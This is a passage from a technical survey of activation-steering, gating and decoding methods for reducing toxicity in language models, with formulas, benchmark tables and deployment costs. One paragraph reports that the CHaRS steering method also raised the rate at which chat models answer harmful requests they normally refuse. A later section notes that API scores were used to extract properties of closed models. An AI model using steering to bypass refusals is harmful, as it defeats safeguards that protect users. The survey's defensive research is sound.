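where the sum covers all earlier layers. The first term responds to the current gap. The second grows as long as the gap persists, and the third weakens the push when the gap is closing quickly. Suppose the gaps at the first three steered layers are 2, 1 and 0.8, with K_p = 1 and K_i = K_d = 0.1. At the third layer, the vector is 0.8 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.08, about a third larger than the current gap alone would require.

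Nguyen and colleagues tracked how much of the initial gap remained across the layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With the first term alone, the gap levelled off above zero. Adding the second term brought it close to zero, but only after it had overshot zero by a wide margin. Adding the third term reduced the overshoot.

They then applied the controller to Mean-AcT and called the result PID-AcT. The table shows their tests on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each cell gives the share of continuations that a RoBERTa-based classifier labeled toxic, the share that a language model acting as judge labeled toxic, perplexity on Wikipedia text, and accuracy on MMLU.

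| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.2% / 13.4% / 14.0 / 53.1% | 5.8% / 15.0% / 9.1 / 65.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.2% / 5.4% / 14.6 / 51.7% | 1.8% / 6.7% / 9.4 / 64.3% |
| Linear-AcT, layers fitted separately | 1.0% / 5.4% / 14.8 / 51.6% | 1.9% / 6.6% / 9.4 / 64.6% |
| Linear-AcT, layers fitted in order | 1.0% / 4.1% / 15.0 / 51.5% | 1.7% / 6.5% / 9.5 / 64.5% |
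| Mean-AcT, layers fitted in order | 0.7% / 3.2% / 14.9 / 51.8% | 1.2% / 5.1% / 9.8 / 64.2% |
| PID-AcT | 0.5% / 2.9% / 15.2 / 51.3% | 0.7% / 4.4% / 9.6 / 64.5% |

The slope in Linear-AcT's map made little difference. When the layers were fitted separately, Linear-AcT did about as well as the constant vector of contrastive activation addition. When they were fitted in order, the constant shifts of Mean-AcT beat the affine maps on both models. PID-AcT had the lowest toxicity, an eightfold reduction as measured by the classifier. Under the language-model judge, Nguyen and colleagues' figures show a reduction of 4.6-fold on Gemma and 3.4-fold on Llama, although they write that it was as large as under the classifier.

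Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) later reran these methods as competitors to their own in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, with less favourable results. On Gemma 2 2B, PID-AcT left 0.86% of continuations toxic, compared with 0.50% for Mean-AcT. On Llama 3 8B, the two were nearly equal, at 0.70% and 0.72%. On Qwen2.5-14B, neither method reduced toxicity. PID-AcT left 3.5% of continuations toxic and Mean-AcT 3.6%, compared with 3.3% for the unsteered model and 0.8% for Linear-AcT. The slope may therefore matter on some models after all, although Skifstad and colleagues also tuned the rival methods, and better settings might have changed the ranking.

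They also object that PID steering contains no real feedback during generation. The program computes all the gaps in advance from example texts, so each layer receives the same vector whatever the user's prompt is. Their alternative, A-LQR, measures the current hidden state h at every layer and adds

u = (β* − v · h) K v

Here v is the direction from toxic to non-toxic text, scaled to length 1, and β* is the component along v that the operator wants. The matrix K accounts for how later layers respond to the change. If K leaves v unchanged, the push moves the component exactly to β*. With β* = 2, a state whose component is −1 receives a push of 3, and one at 1.8 receives only 0.2. A state at 3 receives a push of −1, back towards toxicity, because β* is a fixed target rather than a minimum.

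Skifstad and colleagues report that A-LQR lowered toxicity to between 0.12% and 0.18% on the three models above. It also raised the perplexity of the generated text, by 37% on Gemma and 24% on Llama, the two smaller models, and by 9% on Qwen.

### Several clusters in place of one average

Steering with a single difference in means also uses the same direction for every kind of toxicity. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, point out that shifting hidden states by this difference is the optimal transport map if the toxic and neutral states follow two normal distributions that differ only in their means. Their plots of hidden states from Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 show several clusters instead.

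Their method, CHaRS, divides the toxic states into clusters with centres aᵢ and the neutral states into clusters with centres bⱼ. A transport plan P then pairs the clusters, assigning most of each toxic cluster to neutral clusters near it. During generation, the program adds a weighted average of the shifts between paired centres:

h′ = h + α Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(h)(bⱼ − aᵢ), with wᵢⱼ(h) ∝ Pᵢⱼ exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

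The exponential gives more weight to toxic clusters close to the current state, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weights add up to one. If σ is very large, distance no longer matters, and the result is the ordinary difference in means.

In the earlier example, insults were at (2, 0), threats at (0, 2) and neutral texts at (0, 0). The average vector barely reduced a threat because 90% of the toxic examples were insults. For the same threat, CHaRS with σ = 1 gives the threat cluster 86% of the weight and the insult cluster 14%. The resulting push of (−0.28, −1.72) moves the threat to (−0.28, 0.28), close to the neutral texts.

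Abdullaev and colleagues report that CHaRS reduced toxicity more than earlier methods that fit the layers in order, without harming perplexity or performance on other tasks. Using clusters also helped make chat models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. On seven instruction-trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, replacing the average vector with CHaRS raised the success rate by 1 to 7 percentage points, for example from 91% to 98% on Gemma 2 9B.

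CHaRS chooses a better direction for each text, but it does not leave harmless text alone. In the example, a neutral state at (0, 0) is equally far from both toxic clusters, so it receives the full average push of (−1.8, −0.2). Because the weights add up to one, they cannot all shrink to zero when a state needs no correction.

### Gates for inputs and tokens

A gate supplies that option. In its simplest form, it multiplies the steering vector by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the hidden state:

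h′ = h + α g(h) v

CAST (conditional activation steering) uses a gate that is either open or closed. It compares the hidden state with a condition direction c, which comes from examples of text that does and does not need steering:

g(h) = 1 if cos(h, c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose c is (1, 0) and the threshold θ is 0.5. The state (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with c, so the program adds the full vector. The state (1, 4) has a cosine of 0.24, so the program leaves it unchanged. CAST was designed to decide once for a whole input, but a program can apply the same test to the latest hidden state at each step.

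Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a sliding scale. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier for each layer to estimate the probability that a state comes from toxic text. It then uses this probability to blend the original state with the steered one:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h), with g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

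T can be any steering method, including Linear-AcT. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the classifier gives g(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(a − 2.5))). A toxic activation of 6 has a gate value of almost 1, so it moves to about 2, as it would without the gate. A neutral activation of 1 has a gate value of about 0.05, so it moves only to 0.93 instead of −0.5.

Each training example for the classifier is the average of the hidden states across a text, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic, and an insult may begin with several polite words. But during generation the classifier has to classify single tokens, whose states vary more than averages do. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the classifier's probabilities are still well calibrated.

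A linear classifier can also overfit, because a layer's hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the training set usually contains fewer texts than that. The classifier can then separate toxic from harmless training texts perfectly by relying on noise. DSAS therefore first reduces the states to the few directions along which they vary most. If the classifier still can't separate toxic from harmless text at some layer, the gate there tends to stay near 0.5 and applies a half-strength push to all text. An operator can avoid this by leaving such layers out.

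Using a separate gate at each layer also prevents some unnecessary steering. Once steering at an early layer has moved the hidden state away from the toxic region, the classifiers at later layers return lower probabilities, so the steering there is weaker.

### Gates for single dimensions

CAST and DSAS determine when to steer, but when they do, the vector can still change every number in the hidden state. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAPS* that many of these changes are pointless because some dimensions carry no information about toxicity and others may already have a harmless value at the current token. Changing those dimensions cannot make the text less toxic but can disturb whatever else they encode.

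GAPS adds two gates for each dimension. A separability gate, which the program computes once in advance, keeps a dimension only if its values differ reliably between toxic and neutral texts. It uses the AUROC, the same measure that AurA applies to neurons, and requires

|AUROC − 0.5| > 7σ₀, with σ₀ = √[(N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁N₂)]

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of toxic and neutral examples, and σ₀ is the standard deviation that the AUROC would have by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.0154, so the gate keeps dimensions with an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61.

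A posterior gate runs at every token. It models the toxic and neutral values of each dimension as two bell curves and opens only if the current value is more likely under the toxic one. The full update is

h′ = h + α g(h) (m_sep × m_post(h)) × v

where the two masks m contain a 1 or a 0 for each dimension, the multiplication works dimension by dimension, and g is the gate from CAST or DSAS.

In the one-dimensional example, the toxic curve is higher than the neutral one for values above 2.42. The gate therefore opens for an activation of 6 but stays closed for a neutral activation of 1 and for a toxic activation of 2, which already looks neutral. Because the toxic curve is wider, it is also higher for values below −2.42. The gate would therefore also open for an activation of −3, and the vector would push it even further from the neutral mean. Values that low are very rare here, but the example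 shows that the gate can open for a dimension that the vector's fixed direction then makes worse.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested the gates on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-1.7B, with steering at layer 15. They generated ten continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts and used a RoBERTa-based classifier to measure the share of all continuations that were toxic. For each method, they varied the steering strength to get a curve of toxicity against perplexity on Wikipedia text.

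On both models, CAST and DSAS had lower perplexity than constant steering at the same toxicity, and adding GAPS lowered perplexity further or left it unchanged. On Gemma, GAPS also preserved much more of the MMLU score at the same toxicity, while on Qwen all methods preserved it about equally across most of the toxicity range.

The table compares the methods under the same limit on lost capability. Each cell gives the share of toxic continuations, perplexity, and the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer on MMLU.

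| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% / 16.1 / 0.586 | 6.42% / 13.4 / 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70% / 15.9 / 0.570 | 3.56% / 14.0 / 0.550 |
| CAST with separability gate | 2.78% / 16.1 / 0.570 | 3.20% / 14.0 / 0.546 |
| CAST with posterior gate | 3.06% / 15.5 / 0.571 | 2.16% / 14.0 / 0.542 |
| CAST with both gates (GAPS) | 2.14% / 15.7 / 0.569 | 2.12% / 14.0 / 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52% / 15.8 / 0.573 | 4.06% / 13.8 / 0.545 |

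Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had reported that DSAS reduces toxicity more than CAST while preserving more performance. In this test, DSAS did slightly better than CAST on Gemma but worse on Qwen, so its sliding scale was not consistently better than CAST's yes-or-no gate.

Selecting dimensions made a larger difference. The biggest gain came from adding GAPS to DSAS on Gemma, which cut the share of toxic continuations from 3.52% to 0.48%. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the posterior gate. This is clear for CAST on Qwen, where the posterior gate alone did almost as well as both gates together. For CAST on Gemma, however, the separability gate alone reduced toxicity more than the posterior gate alone.

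They also tried a simpler gate that opens whenever an activation lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic mean. It lowered CAST's toxicity on Qwen to 2.52% but raised it on Gemma from 3.70% to 4.52%. The one-dimensional example suggests a weakness in this rule, since the toxic range there, −1 to 9, includes most neutral activations. Comparing the two curves avoids this mistake because it accounts for how common a value is in neutral text.

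### Spending a fixed budget of tokens

One gated method may do better than another because it steers better-chosen tokens or because it steers more of them. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations in *Right Token, Right Time* by giving every gate the same budget p, the share of tokens it may steer. All gates also use the same strength and the same direction, which comes from ten sparse features, so they differ only in which tokens they select.

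Their first gate, CFP (contrastive feature projection), steers the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the wanted behaviour. With u as the direction away from toxicity, the rule is

steer token t if hₜ · u ≤ τ

The program sets the threshold τ by trying different values on separate prompts until the gate steers the required share of tokens. With a budget of 0.2, the gate would steer the two tokens with the lowest alignment out of ten typical of those prompts. This method is similar to the per-token steering of Goyal and colleagues, but it explicitly limits how often it steers.

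CFP looks only at the current token, so it can't distinguish a brief dip in alignment from the start of a hostile passage. Their second gate, CLABS (closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering), adds a memory. It first expresses the alignment as ŝₜ, the number of standard deviations above or below its usual value, and compares this with a target s*. The control rule is

eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β) ēₜ₋₁ + β eₜ

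pₜ = p₀ + κ_p eₜ + κᵢ ēₜ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The error eₜ measures how far the current token falls short of the target, and ēₜ is a running average of recent errors. The program steers the token with probability pₜ. It sets the constant p₀ by trial, again so that the overall share of steered tokens matches the budget. Eshraghi and colleagues used s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1, κᵢ = 0.2 and β = 0.2 in their experiments. With this β, the running average reflects about the last five tokens.

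Suppose p₀ is −0.4 and the current token has an alignment of 0.25, so its error is 0.5. If recent tokens were on target and the previous running average was 0, the new average is 0.1 and the steering probability is −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.12. If the text has been drifting off target and the previous average was 1.5, the new average is 1.3 and the probability is 0.36, three times as high for the same token.

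A rule that reacts to its own effects can become unstable, for example by overcorrecting in alternate directions. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS remains stable under certain conditions, but the proof holds only for a linear approximation of the model:

ŝₜ₊₁ = φ ŝₜ + (1 − φ) s₀ + g mₜ + noise

Here φ is how strongly alignment carries over from one token to the next, s₀ is the alignment that unsteered text tends to return to, mₜ is 1 if the program steers the token and 0 if it doesn't, and g is the effect of steering. With a = φ − gκ_p, the rule is stable if 0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β. The memory then reduces the remaining error but cannot eliminate it.

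The proof also assumes that pₜ stays strictly between 0 and 1. With κ_p = 1, an increase of one standard deviation in the error is enough to raise pₜ from 0 to 1. For many tokens, pₜ would therefore probably reach 0 or 1, and the proof doesn't apply there. The case for CLABS thus depends mainly on the experiments.

### Results at matched budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues compared the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using them to reduce toxicity and to make text more fearful or sad. CFP and CLABS had the largest effect at every budget. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random selection or of gates that steer when the model is uncertain about the next token. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, because gates that can steer nearly every token end up steering mostly the same ones.

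One of their prompts is a crude complaint that an online gaming community has declined. The unsteered model continued it with an insult about the people there. When CFP or CLABS steered about half of the tokens, the continuation was still a complaint about attention-seekers, but without the swearing. A long prompt with instructions to write safe and respectful text did not prevent an obscenity.

A separate experiment on Gemma 2 measured how much the memory contributes. With half of the tokens steered, choosing them at random lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. Using the running average alone lowered it by 0.15, the current error alone by 0.21, and the full CLABS rule by 0.24. Most of the improvement over random selection came from using the current error. Adding the memory lowered the score by a further 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each of the two results. Perplexity was 8.4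 without steering, 8.6 with CLABS, and 9.8 with random selection.

To test side effects, Eshraghi and colleagues applied the toxicity steering to 200 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the steered answers against the unsteered ones. The table shows the steered answers' win rate under each judge, followed by perplexity, with a budget of one half for all the gates.

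| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / – / 23.0 | – / – / 21.4 |
| All | 43 / 45 / 41.2 | 43 / 46 / 36.9 |
| Random half | 50 / 52 / 30.2 | 51 / 53 / 27.8 |
| Most uncertain | 54 / 54 / 28.1 | 53 / 54 / 26.1 |
| CFP | 57 / 56 / 24.5 | 57 / 56 / 22.8 |
| CLABS | 56 / 56 / 23.9 | 56 / 55 / 22.3 |

Steering every token nearly doubled perplexity on Gemma, while CLABS raised it by 4% on both models. CFP and CLABS were the only gates for which both judges preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones at every budget tested.

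This comparison may be less well matched than the toxicity tests. Eshraghi and colleagues checked that each gate kept to its budget on the toxicity and emotion prompts, but not on the AlpacaEval instructions. Ordinary requests should lead to fewer poorly aligned tokens, so CFP and CLABS may have steered fewer than half of all tokens, whereas random selection always steers about half. That would be an advantage for an operator, but part of the difference in fluency would then come from steering fewer tokens rather than from choosing better which tokens to steer.

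### When the gate is wrong

If a gate misses toxic text, the model writes what it would have written without steering. If it fires on harmless text, the side effects are the same as under a constant push. Suppose 10% of a model's texts would be toxic without steering and a constant push prevents 80% of those, leaving 2% toxic. A gate that detects 90% of the toxic cases leaves 10% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 2.8% toxic. If it also fires on 5% of the harmless texts, it steers 4.5% of all texts unnecessarily, compared with 90% under the constant push.

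Because the gate leaves more harmless text unsteered, the operator can steer harder when it does act. In this example, preventing 89% of the toxicity in the cases that the gate recognises would bring the total back to 2%. But however hard the operator steers, the total can't fall below 1%, because the gate never acts on the cases it misses. Lowering the gate's threshold would catch more of them, but it would also steer more harmless text.

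The gate's most serious errors are failures to detect toxicity early. At the start of a sentence that will end in an insult, the hidden state may still look harmless, so the gate leaves the intervention off. By the time the state looks toxic, the offensive word may already be in the text. This matters most for harmless prompts that lead to toxic text, because the prompt gives the gate little to detect.

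In borderline cases, a sliding gate causes smaller errors than a yes-or-no gate. In the one-dimensional example, DSAS gives a toxic activation of 2 a gate value of 0.27 and moves it to 1.46. A yes-or-no gate that opens only above 2.5 would leave it at 2. DSAS gives a neutral activation of 3 a gate value of 0.73 and moves it to 1.17, whereas the yes-or-no gate would apply the whole map and move it to 0.5.

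Errors in single dimensions are even less serious. In the same example, the GAPS posterior gate stays closed for about 21% of toxic activations and opens for about 8% of neutral ones. The toxic activations it skips already have neutral-looking values, so leaving them unchanged does little harm. Each error also affects only one of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state.

The examples used to build a gate determine which harmless texts it leaves unchanged. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the DSAS classifier against a control set of texts that steering should not alter. If that set contains only everyday conversation, the gate might well activate on a police report that quotes a threat or an essay about slurs. The researchers also trained the gate and the steering map together. When the training objective rewarded only making toxic states look neutral, the gate values approached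 1 for every text, and the method became a constant intervention again. The gate closed only after they added a penalty for changing the hidden states of the control texts.

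## What access each method needs and what it costs to run

A gate such as DSAS or GAPS has to read and change hidden states at every token, so only someone who runs the model can use it. Many developers use a closed model through a provider's API, which returns the finished text and sometimes a few token scores, but no hidden states. Pan and colleagues say in-decoding methods are limited because they often need access to the model's internals.

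### Levels of access

The word list is the least demanding method, since it needs only a setting that adds a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens. The developer sends the numbers once, and they apply to the whole answer, so a penalty can't depend on the preceding token within one request. For example, the developer can't block "moron" by banning "on" only after "mor".

The next level of access is a list of the most probable tokens with their log-probabilities. Formulas that add to the logits also work on log-probabilities, which differ from logits only by a constant at each step. FUDGE scored the 200 most probable tokens, and reward-augmented decoding worked with 20. The classifier method that Diaconescu and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 also takes the most probable candidates, uses Detoxify to score the text each would produce, and subtracts a multiple of the toxicity scores from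 that candidate's logit. Because Detoxify works on text, it does not need the base model's vocabulary.

In their full form, GeDi and DExperts use all the logits, and their helper models must share the base model's vocabulary. A developer can meet this requirement by using the base model as its own helper. Diaconescu and colleagues ran three copies of the conversation through Llama 3.1: one unchanged, one with a context that encouraged the desired style, and one with a context that encouraged toxic text. They combined the three sets of logits with the DExperts formula and appended each sampled token to all three copies. Each extra run uses as much computation as the base model.

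SASA needs to read hidden states, and steering vectors need to change them. PPLM also needs gradients. Computing them takes more memory than generating text, because the program has to keep intermediate results from every layer to work backwards through the model. TIDE doesn't fit this order, because it changes the input vectors but needs neither logits nor gradients.

| Method family | Access while generating | Needed beforehand | Extra work per token |
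|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Bias setting | List of words | One addition per listed token |
| Classifier on candidates (FUDGE, reward-augmented decoding) | Scores of the top 20 to 200 tokens | Classifier trained on rated texts | One small-model step per candidate |
| Class-conditional guide (GeDi) | All logits, shared vocabulary | Guide trained on labelled comments | Two runs of the guide |
| Expert and anti-expert (DExperts) | All or the top logits, shared vocabulary | Two fine-tuned helpers | One run of each helper |
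| Stored comments (Goodtriever) | All logits and a vector for the text so far | Two databases of comments | Two searches |
| Self-debiasing | All logits | Written description of toxicity | One base-model run per description |
| Comparing layers (DSCD) | Reading hidden states | Sample answers, or a toxic layer fixed in advance | Output step at earlier layers |
| Boundary in hidden states (SASA) | Logits and reading hidden states | Boundary fitted to rated comments | One hidden state and distance per candidate |
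| Steering vector | Changing hidden states | Pairs of texts, often 20 to several hundred | One vector addition per steered layer |
| Toxification reversal | Changing attention outputs | Two prefixes | Two base-model runs |
| Damping neurons (AurA) | Changing neuron responses, or editing weights once | 2,500 labelled comments | One multiplication per damped neuron, or none |
| Sparse features | Changing hidden states | Trained autoencoder | One vector addition, plus the encoder if activations matter |
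| Gated steering (CAST, DSAS, GAPS) | Reading and changing hidden states | Toxic and neutral texts | A small classifier or comparison per steered layer |
| Gradient search (PPLM) | Gradients and changing stored keys and values | Classifier on hidden states | Three to ten rounds forwards and backwards |
| Trial changes to the input (TIDE) | Changing input vectors | Toxicity scorer for finished text | Several whole continuations per round |

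### Partial access: DExperts on GPT-3

Liu and colleagues showed with GPT-3 Ada that a logit method can work with partial access. They could adjust the scores of only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, yet toxicity fell to about the same level as on GPT-2, where they had access to all the logits.

The missing tokens mattered little, probably because DExperts is designed to discard unlikely tokens before steering anyway. But after a toxic prompt, a short list may contain no harmless token to promote. This risk is greater with 20 tokens than with 100.

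A developer who steers a model through a provider's API has to choose each token and send back the extended text before getting the next one, because the provider's software can't run the developer's helpers. A 20-token continuation takes 20 successive requests, and network delays may add more time than the helpers do. With a chat API, the model may also treat the unfinished text as a complete message and start a new reply. GPT-3 Ada, a text-completion model, did not have this problem.

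### What commercial APIs offer in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its chat API, still describes both kinds of control. Developers can give individual tokens a bias between −100 and 100, which is added to the logits before sampling. A bias of −1 cuts a token's probability relative to the other tokens to 37% of what it was, and −100 effectively bans it. Developers can also request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, a fifth of what Liu and colleagues received. But OpenAI warns that support for these settings varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer.

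Developers can get log-probabilities from the newest models only if they can turn this reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The older GPT-5.6 also accepts it, according to an earlier version of *Using GPT-6*. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it, so the same rule would leave them without log-probabilities. Developers therefore can't use methods that reweight candidate tokens with OpenAI's most capable models.

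Support for token bias is less clear. *Using GPT-6* doesn't include it among the settings to remove, but that doesn't establish that every GPT-6 model accepts it. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed token bias and log-probabilities as unsupported for all reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, in its 2025 documentation. A developer who wants to ban words would need to test the setting on the exact model and provider.

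OpenAI has announced shutdown dates for older models without hidden reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo will shut down on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Weights & Biases, which sells machine-learning tools and hosts open-weight models, includes token bias and log-probabilities in the request format for its chat API, but some models may not respond to these fields.

A logit method could also work better with reasoning turned off, because the probabilities of an answer's tokens depend on everything the model wrote before them, including its hidden reasoning. A developer's expert and anti-expert would have only the visible text, so they would predict the next token from a different context. Requesting one token at a time could also start new reasoning before each token. If the model used 300 reasoning tokens each time, a 20-token answer would add 6,000 reasoning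 tokens, which OpenAI bills as output.

### Why providers restrict scores

In 2024, researchers used the token scores available through commercial APIs to recover some properties of closed models, including the size of their hidden states. This is possible because a model computes all its logits from a single hidden state with the same output layer, so the logits contain information about that layer. Some providers then restricted their APIs.

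Competitors could also use token scores to train a copy of the model, because probabilities show how likely the alternatives to each sampled token were, which the text alone does not. This gives providers a commercial reason to limit access to scores, although it may not explain every restriction. *Using GPT-6* does not explain why access to log-probabilities depends on the reasoning setting.

For a developer who uses a closed model, most practical options work outside the decoding loop. The developer can put guidance in the prompt, which did the most to reduce the gap to users' preferences in Diaconescu and colleagues' comparison. The developer can also generate several answers and keep the least toxic one. OpenAI's chat API allows up to 128 answers per request, but charges for all of them. The API can also run a moderation model on the output and either return its scores or block the answer.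 These options need neither logits nor hidden states, but they can't correct a sentence while the model is writing it.

### Measured running times

A developer who downloads open weights can use every method in the table, but has to decide how much delay and memory to accept. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics processor, with GPT-2 Large generating continuations of up to 20 tokens. The last column below shows their times multiplied by 250,000, the number of continuations in the usual test with 10,000 prompts, assuming the processor generates them one after another.

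| Method | Seconds per continuation | Relative to unsteered | Time for 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.094 | 1.0 | 6.5 hours |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.186 | 2.0 | 13 hours |
| DExperts, medium helpers | 0.240 | 2.6 | 17 hours |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.248 | 2.6 | 17 hours |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 | 19 hours |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.334 | 3.6 | 23 hours |
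| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 | 73 days |

Liu and colleagues say DExperts takes two to three times as long as unsteered generation, though with the large helpers it took slightly more than three times as long. With medium helpers, it was about 100 times faster than PPLM, because most of PPLM's running time goes to repeated gradient calculations.

The helpers' parameter count does not predict the delay well. The two small helpers together have 248 million parameters, about a third as many as the base model, but they doubled the running time. A processor has to work through a model's layers in order, and for small models the fixed time needed to start each operation can exceed the time spent on arithmetic. Running the helpers at the same time as the base model could reduce the delay if the processor has spare capacity.

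As with reward-augmented decoding, the relative amount of added computation should fall as the base model grows. Two helpers with 1 billion parameters each would add about 25% to the arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter model, but only about 3% to that of a 70-billion-parameter one. GeDi's timings fit this pattern. Generation took 2.9 times as long with GeDi on GPT-2 Large, but only 1.6 times as long in Krause and colleagues' own test on GPT-2 XL, which is twice as large. The two tests also used different hardware and software, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

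The helpers also have to be trained once before use. On a single graphics processor, Liu and colleagues trained both small helpers in about 3 hours, the medium ones in 8 and the large ones in 16. The expert took most of this time because it was trained on the non-toxic comments, and there were almost nine times as many of these as toxic ones. Fine-tuning the large anti-expert took 1 hour and 37 minutes.

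### The cost of adding a vector

Adding a steering vector takes far less computation. In a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, adding a vector at one layer takes 4,096 multiplications and additions per token. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion such operations per token, so the vector adds about 0.00005%. Steering all 32 layers would still add less than 0.002%.

A gate that compares the hidden state with one direction adds little computation, just another 4,096 multiplications per layer. Sparse features can require more. At each steered layer, the autoencoder's encoder needs about 65 million multiplications to compute the activations of 16,000 features, or 0.8% of the model's own work. Constant steering with one feature avoids this computation because it doesn't depend on the activations.

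The difference in memory is just as large. At two bytes per number, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, two 1-billion-parameter helpers together take up 4 gigabytes, and one vector takes up 8 kilobytes. Self-debiasing needs no additional weights, but the program must store a second set of keys and values for the text with the toxic prefix.

These figures cover arithmetic and storage, not measured running time. Moving data between the processor and slower memory, or interrupting the model after each layer to run separate code, can take much longer than the addition.

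### Serving many users at once

Research code usually handles one experiment at a time, but a public service batches requests from many users and computes the next token for all of them together. For 64 requests and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each step produces about 8 million logits, in one row per request. Requests join and leave the batch at different times, so a steering program has to track which row belongs to which user. It also has to apply each user's steering strength without processing the rows one by one.

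Serving software has a standard place for changes to logits. In vLLM, a widely used open-source server, a logit processor is a function that edits the scores before sampling. Since a redesign in 2025, custom processors in vLLM work on the whole batch, and the operator loads them when the server starts. This setup suits word lists and simple penalties. DExperts is harder to implement this way because the server has to keep three models at the same point in every text. Self-debiasing is also harder because it runs two versions of each prompt, which the server would normally treat as unrelated requests.

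Hidden states are less accessible in fast servers. In ordinary PyTorch, the software library in which researchers write most language models, an operator can attach a hook, a function that runs after a layer and replaces its output. Servers often compile the model or record its operations once and replay them, and a hook added later may then have no effect. The operator can build the vector addition into the model's code before compilation. Within a batch, the formula for request r is

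h′ᵣ = hᵣ + αᵣv

Setting αᵣ to zero turns steering off for that user without interrupting the others. Users who need different vectors can each have their own vᵣ, which adds a small lookup.

Servers also save time by reusing stored keys and values when several prompts begin with the same text. Steering the prompt changes these keys and values, so the server must not reuse them for an unsteered request or one with a different steering strength. Adding the vector only after the prompt, as Panickssery and colleagues did, avoids this problem for the first answer. The problem can return in the next turn of a conversation, when that steered answer becomes part of the prompt.

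### Speculative decoding

Many servers use speculative decoding to generate text faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. If the draft model gives a proposed token the probability q and the large model gives it p, the server accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, the server draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. This method samples text with exactly the large model's probabilities but runs the large model fewer times.

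Steering changes the large model's token probabilities, so the draft model's proposals may match them less well. Suppose the draft model gives a toxic token a probability of 0.6 and a harmless one 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The server accepts a proposal with probability min(0.6, 0.7) + min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.9. If steering changes the large model's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the acceptance rate drops to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. With four proposals at a time and the same acceptance rate at each position, the server would produce an average of 1.9 tokens per run of the large model instead of 4.1.

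Applying the same logit correction to the draft model raises acceptance to 97% in this example. But for a method such as DExperts, the helper models then have to run before each draft token, which uses up part of the time saved. The operator can't simply add the large model's steering vector to the draft model, because the draft model's hidden states have different meanings and usually a different size. The operator would have to compute a second vector or accept more rejections.

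Methods that keep information from earlier tokens need extra care with speculative decoding. CLABS updates its running average at each token, so when the server rejects proposed tokens, the program must also restore the average to its earlier value. The 2025 versions of vLLM avoided such problems by not allowing custom logit processors during speculative decoding, so operators had to choose between the two. Giving up speculative decoding could slow generation far more than the steering calculation itself.

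## What steering does to fluency, diversity and knowledge

Steering slows generation and can also make text incoherent, repetitive or false. The damage has several causes, and the usual quality measures detect some of them better than others.

### How steering damages text

A large logit correction can promote a token that makes no sense in context, so DExperts first truncates the base model's list of candidates. But truncation can leave too few good candidates. Suppose only five tokens remain after "The referee was a", and a classifier heavily penalises four of them. The program will almost always choose the fifth, even if the base model gave it a probability of 2%.

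Strong guidance also magnifies meaningless differences between harmless tokens. In *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Coroi (2026) subtracted α times a weighted sum of Detoxify scores from each candidate's log-probability, with α = 30,000. α is this large because the weights and most of the scores are tiny. Suppose the weight is 0.02 and two harmless candidates score 0.001 and 0.002. The second candidate's log-probability falls by 0.6 more than the first's, which cuts its relative probability by 45%. At α = 80,000, the highest value Coroi tried, the cut would be 80%.

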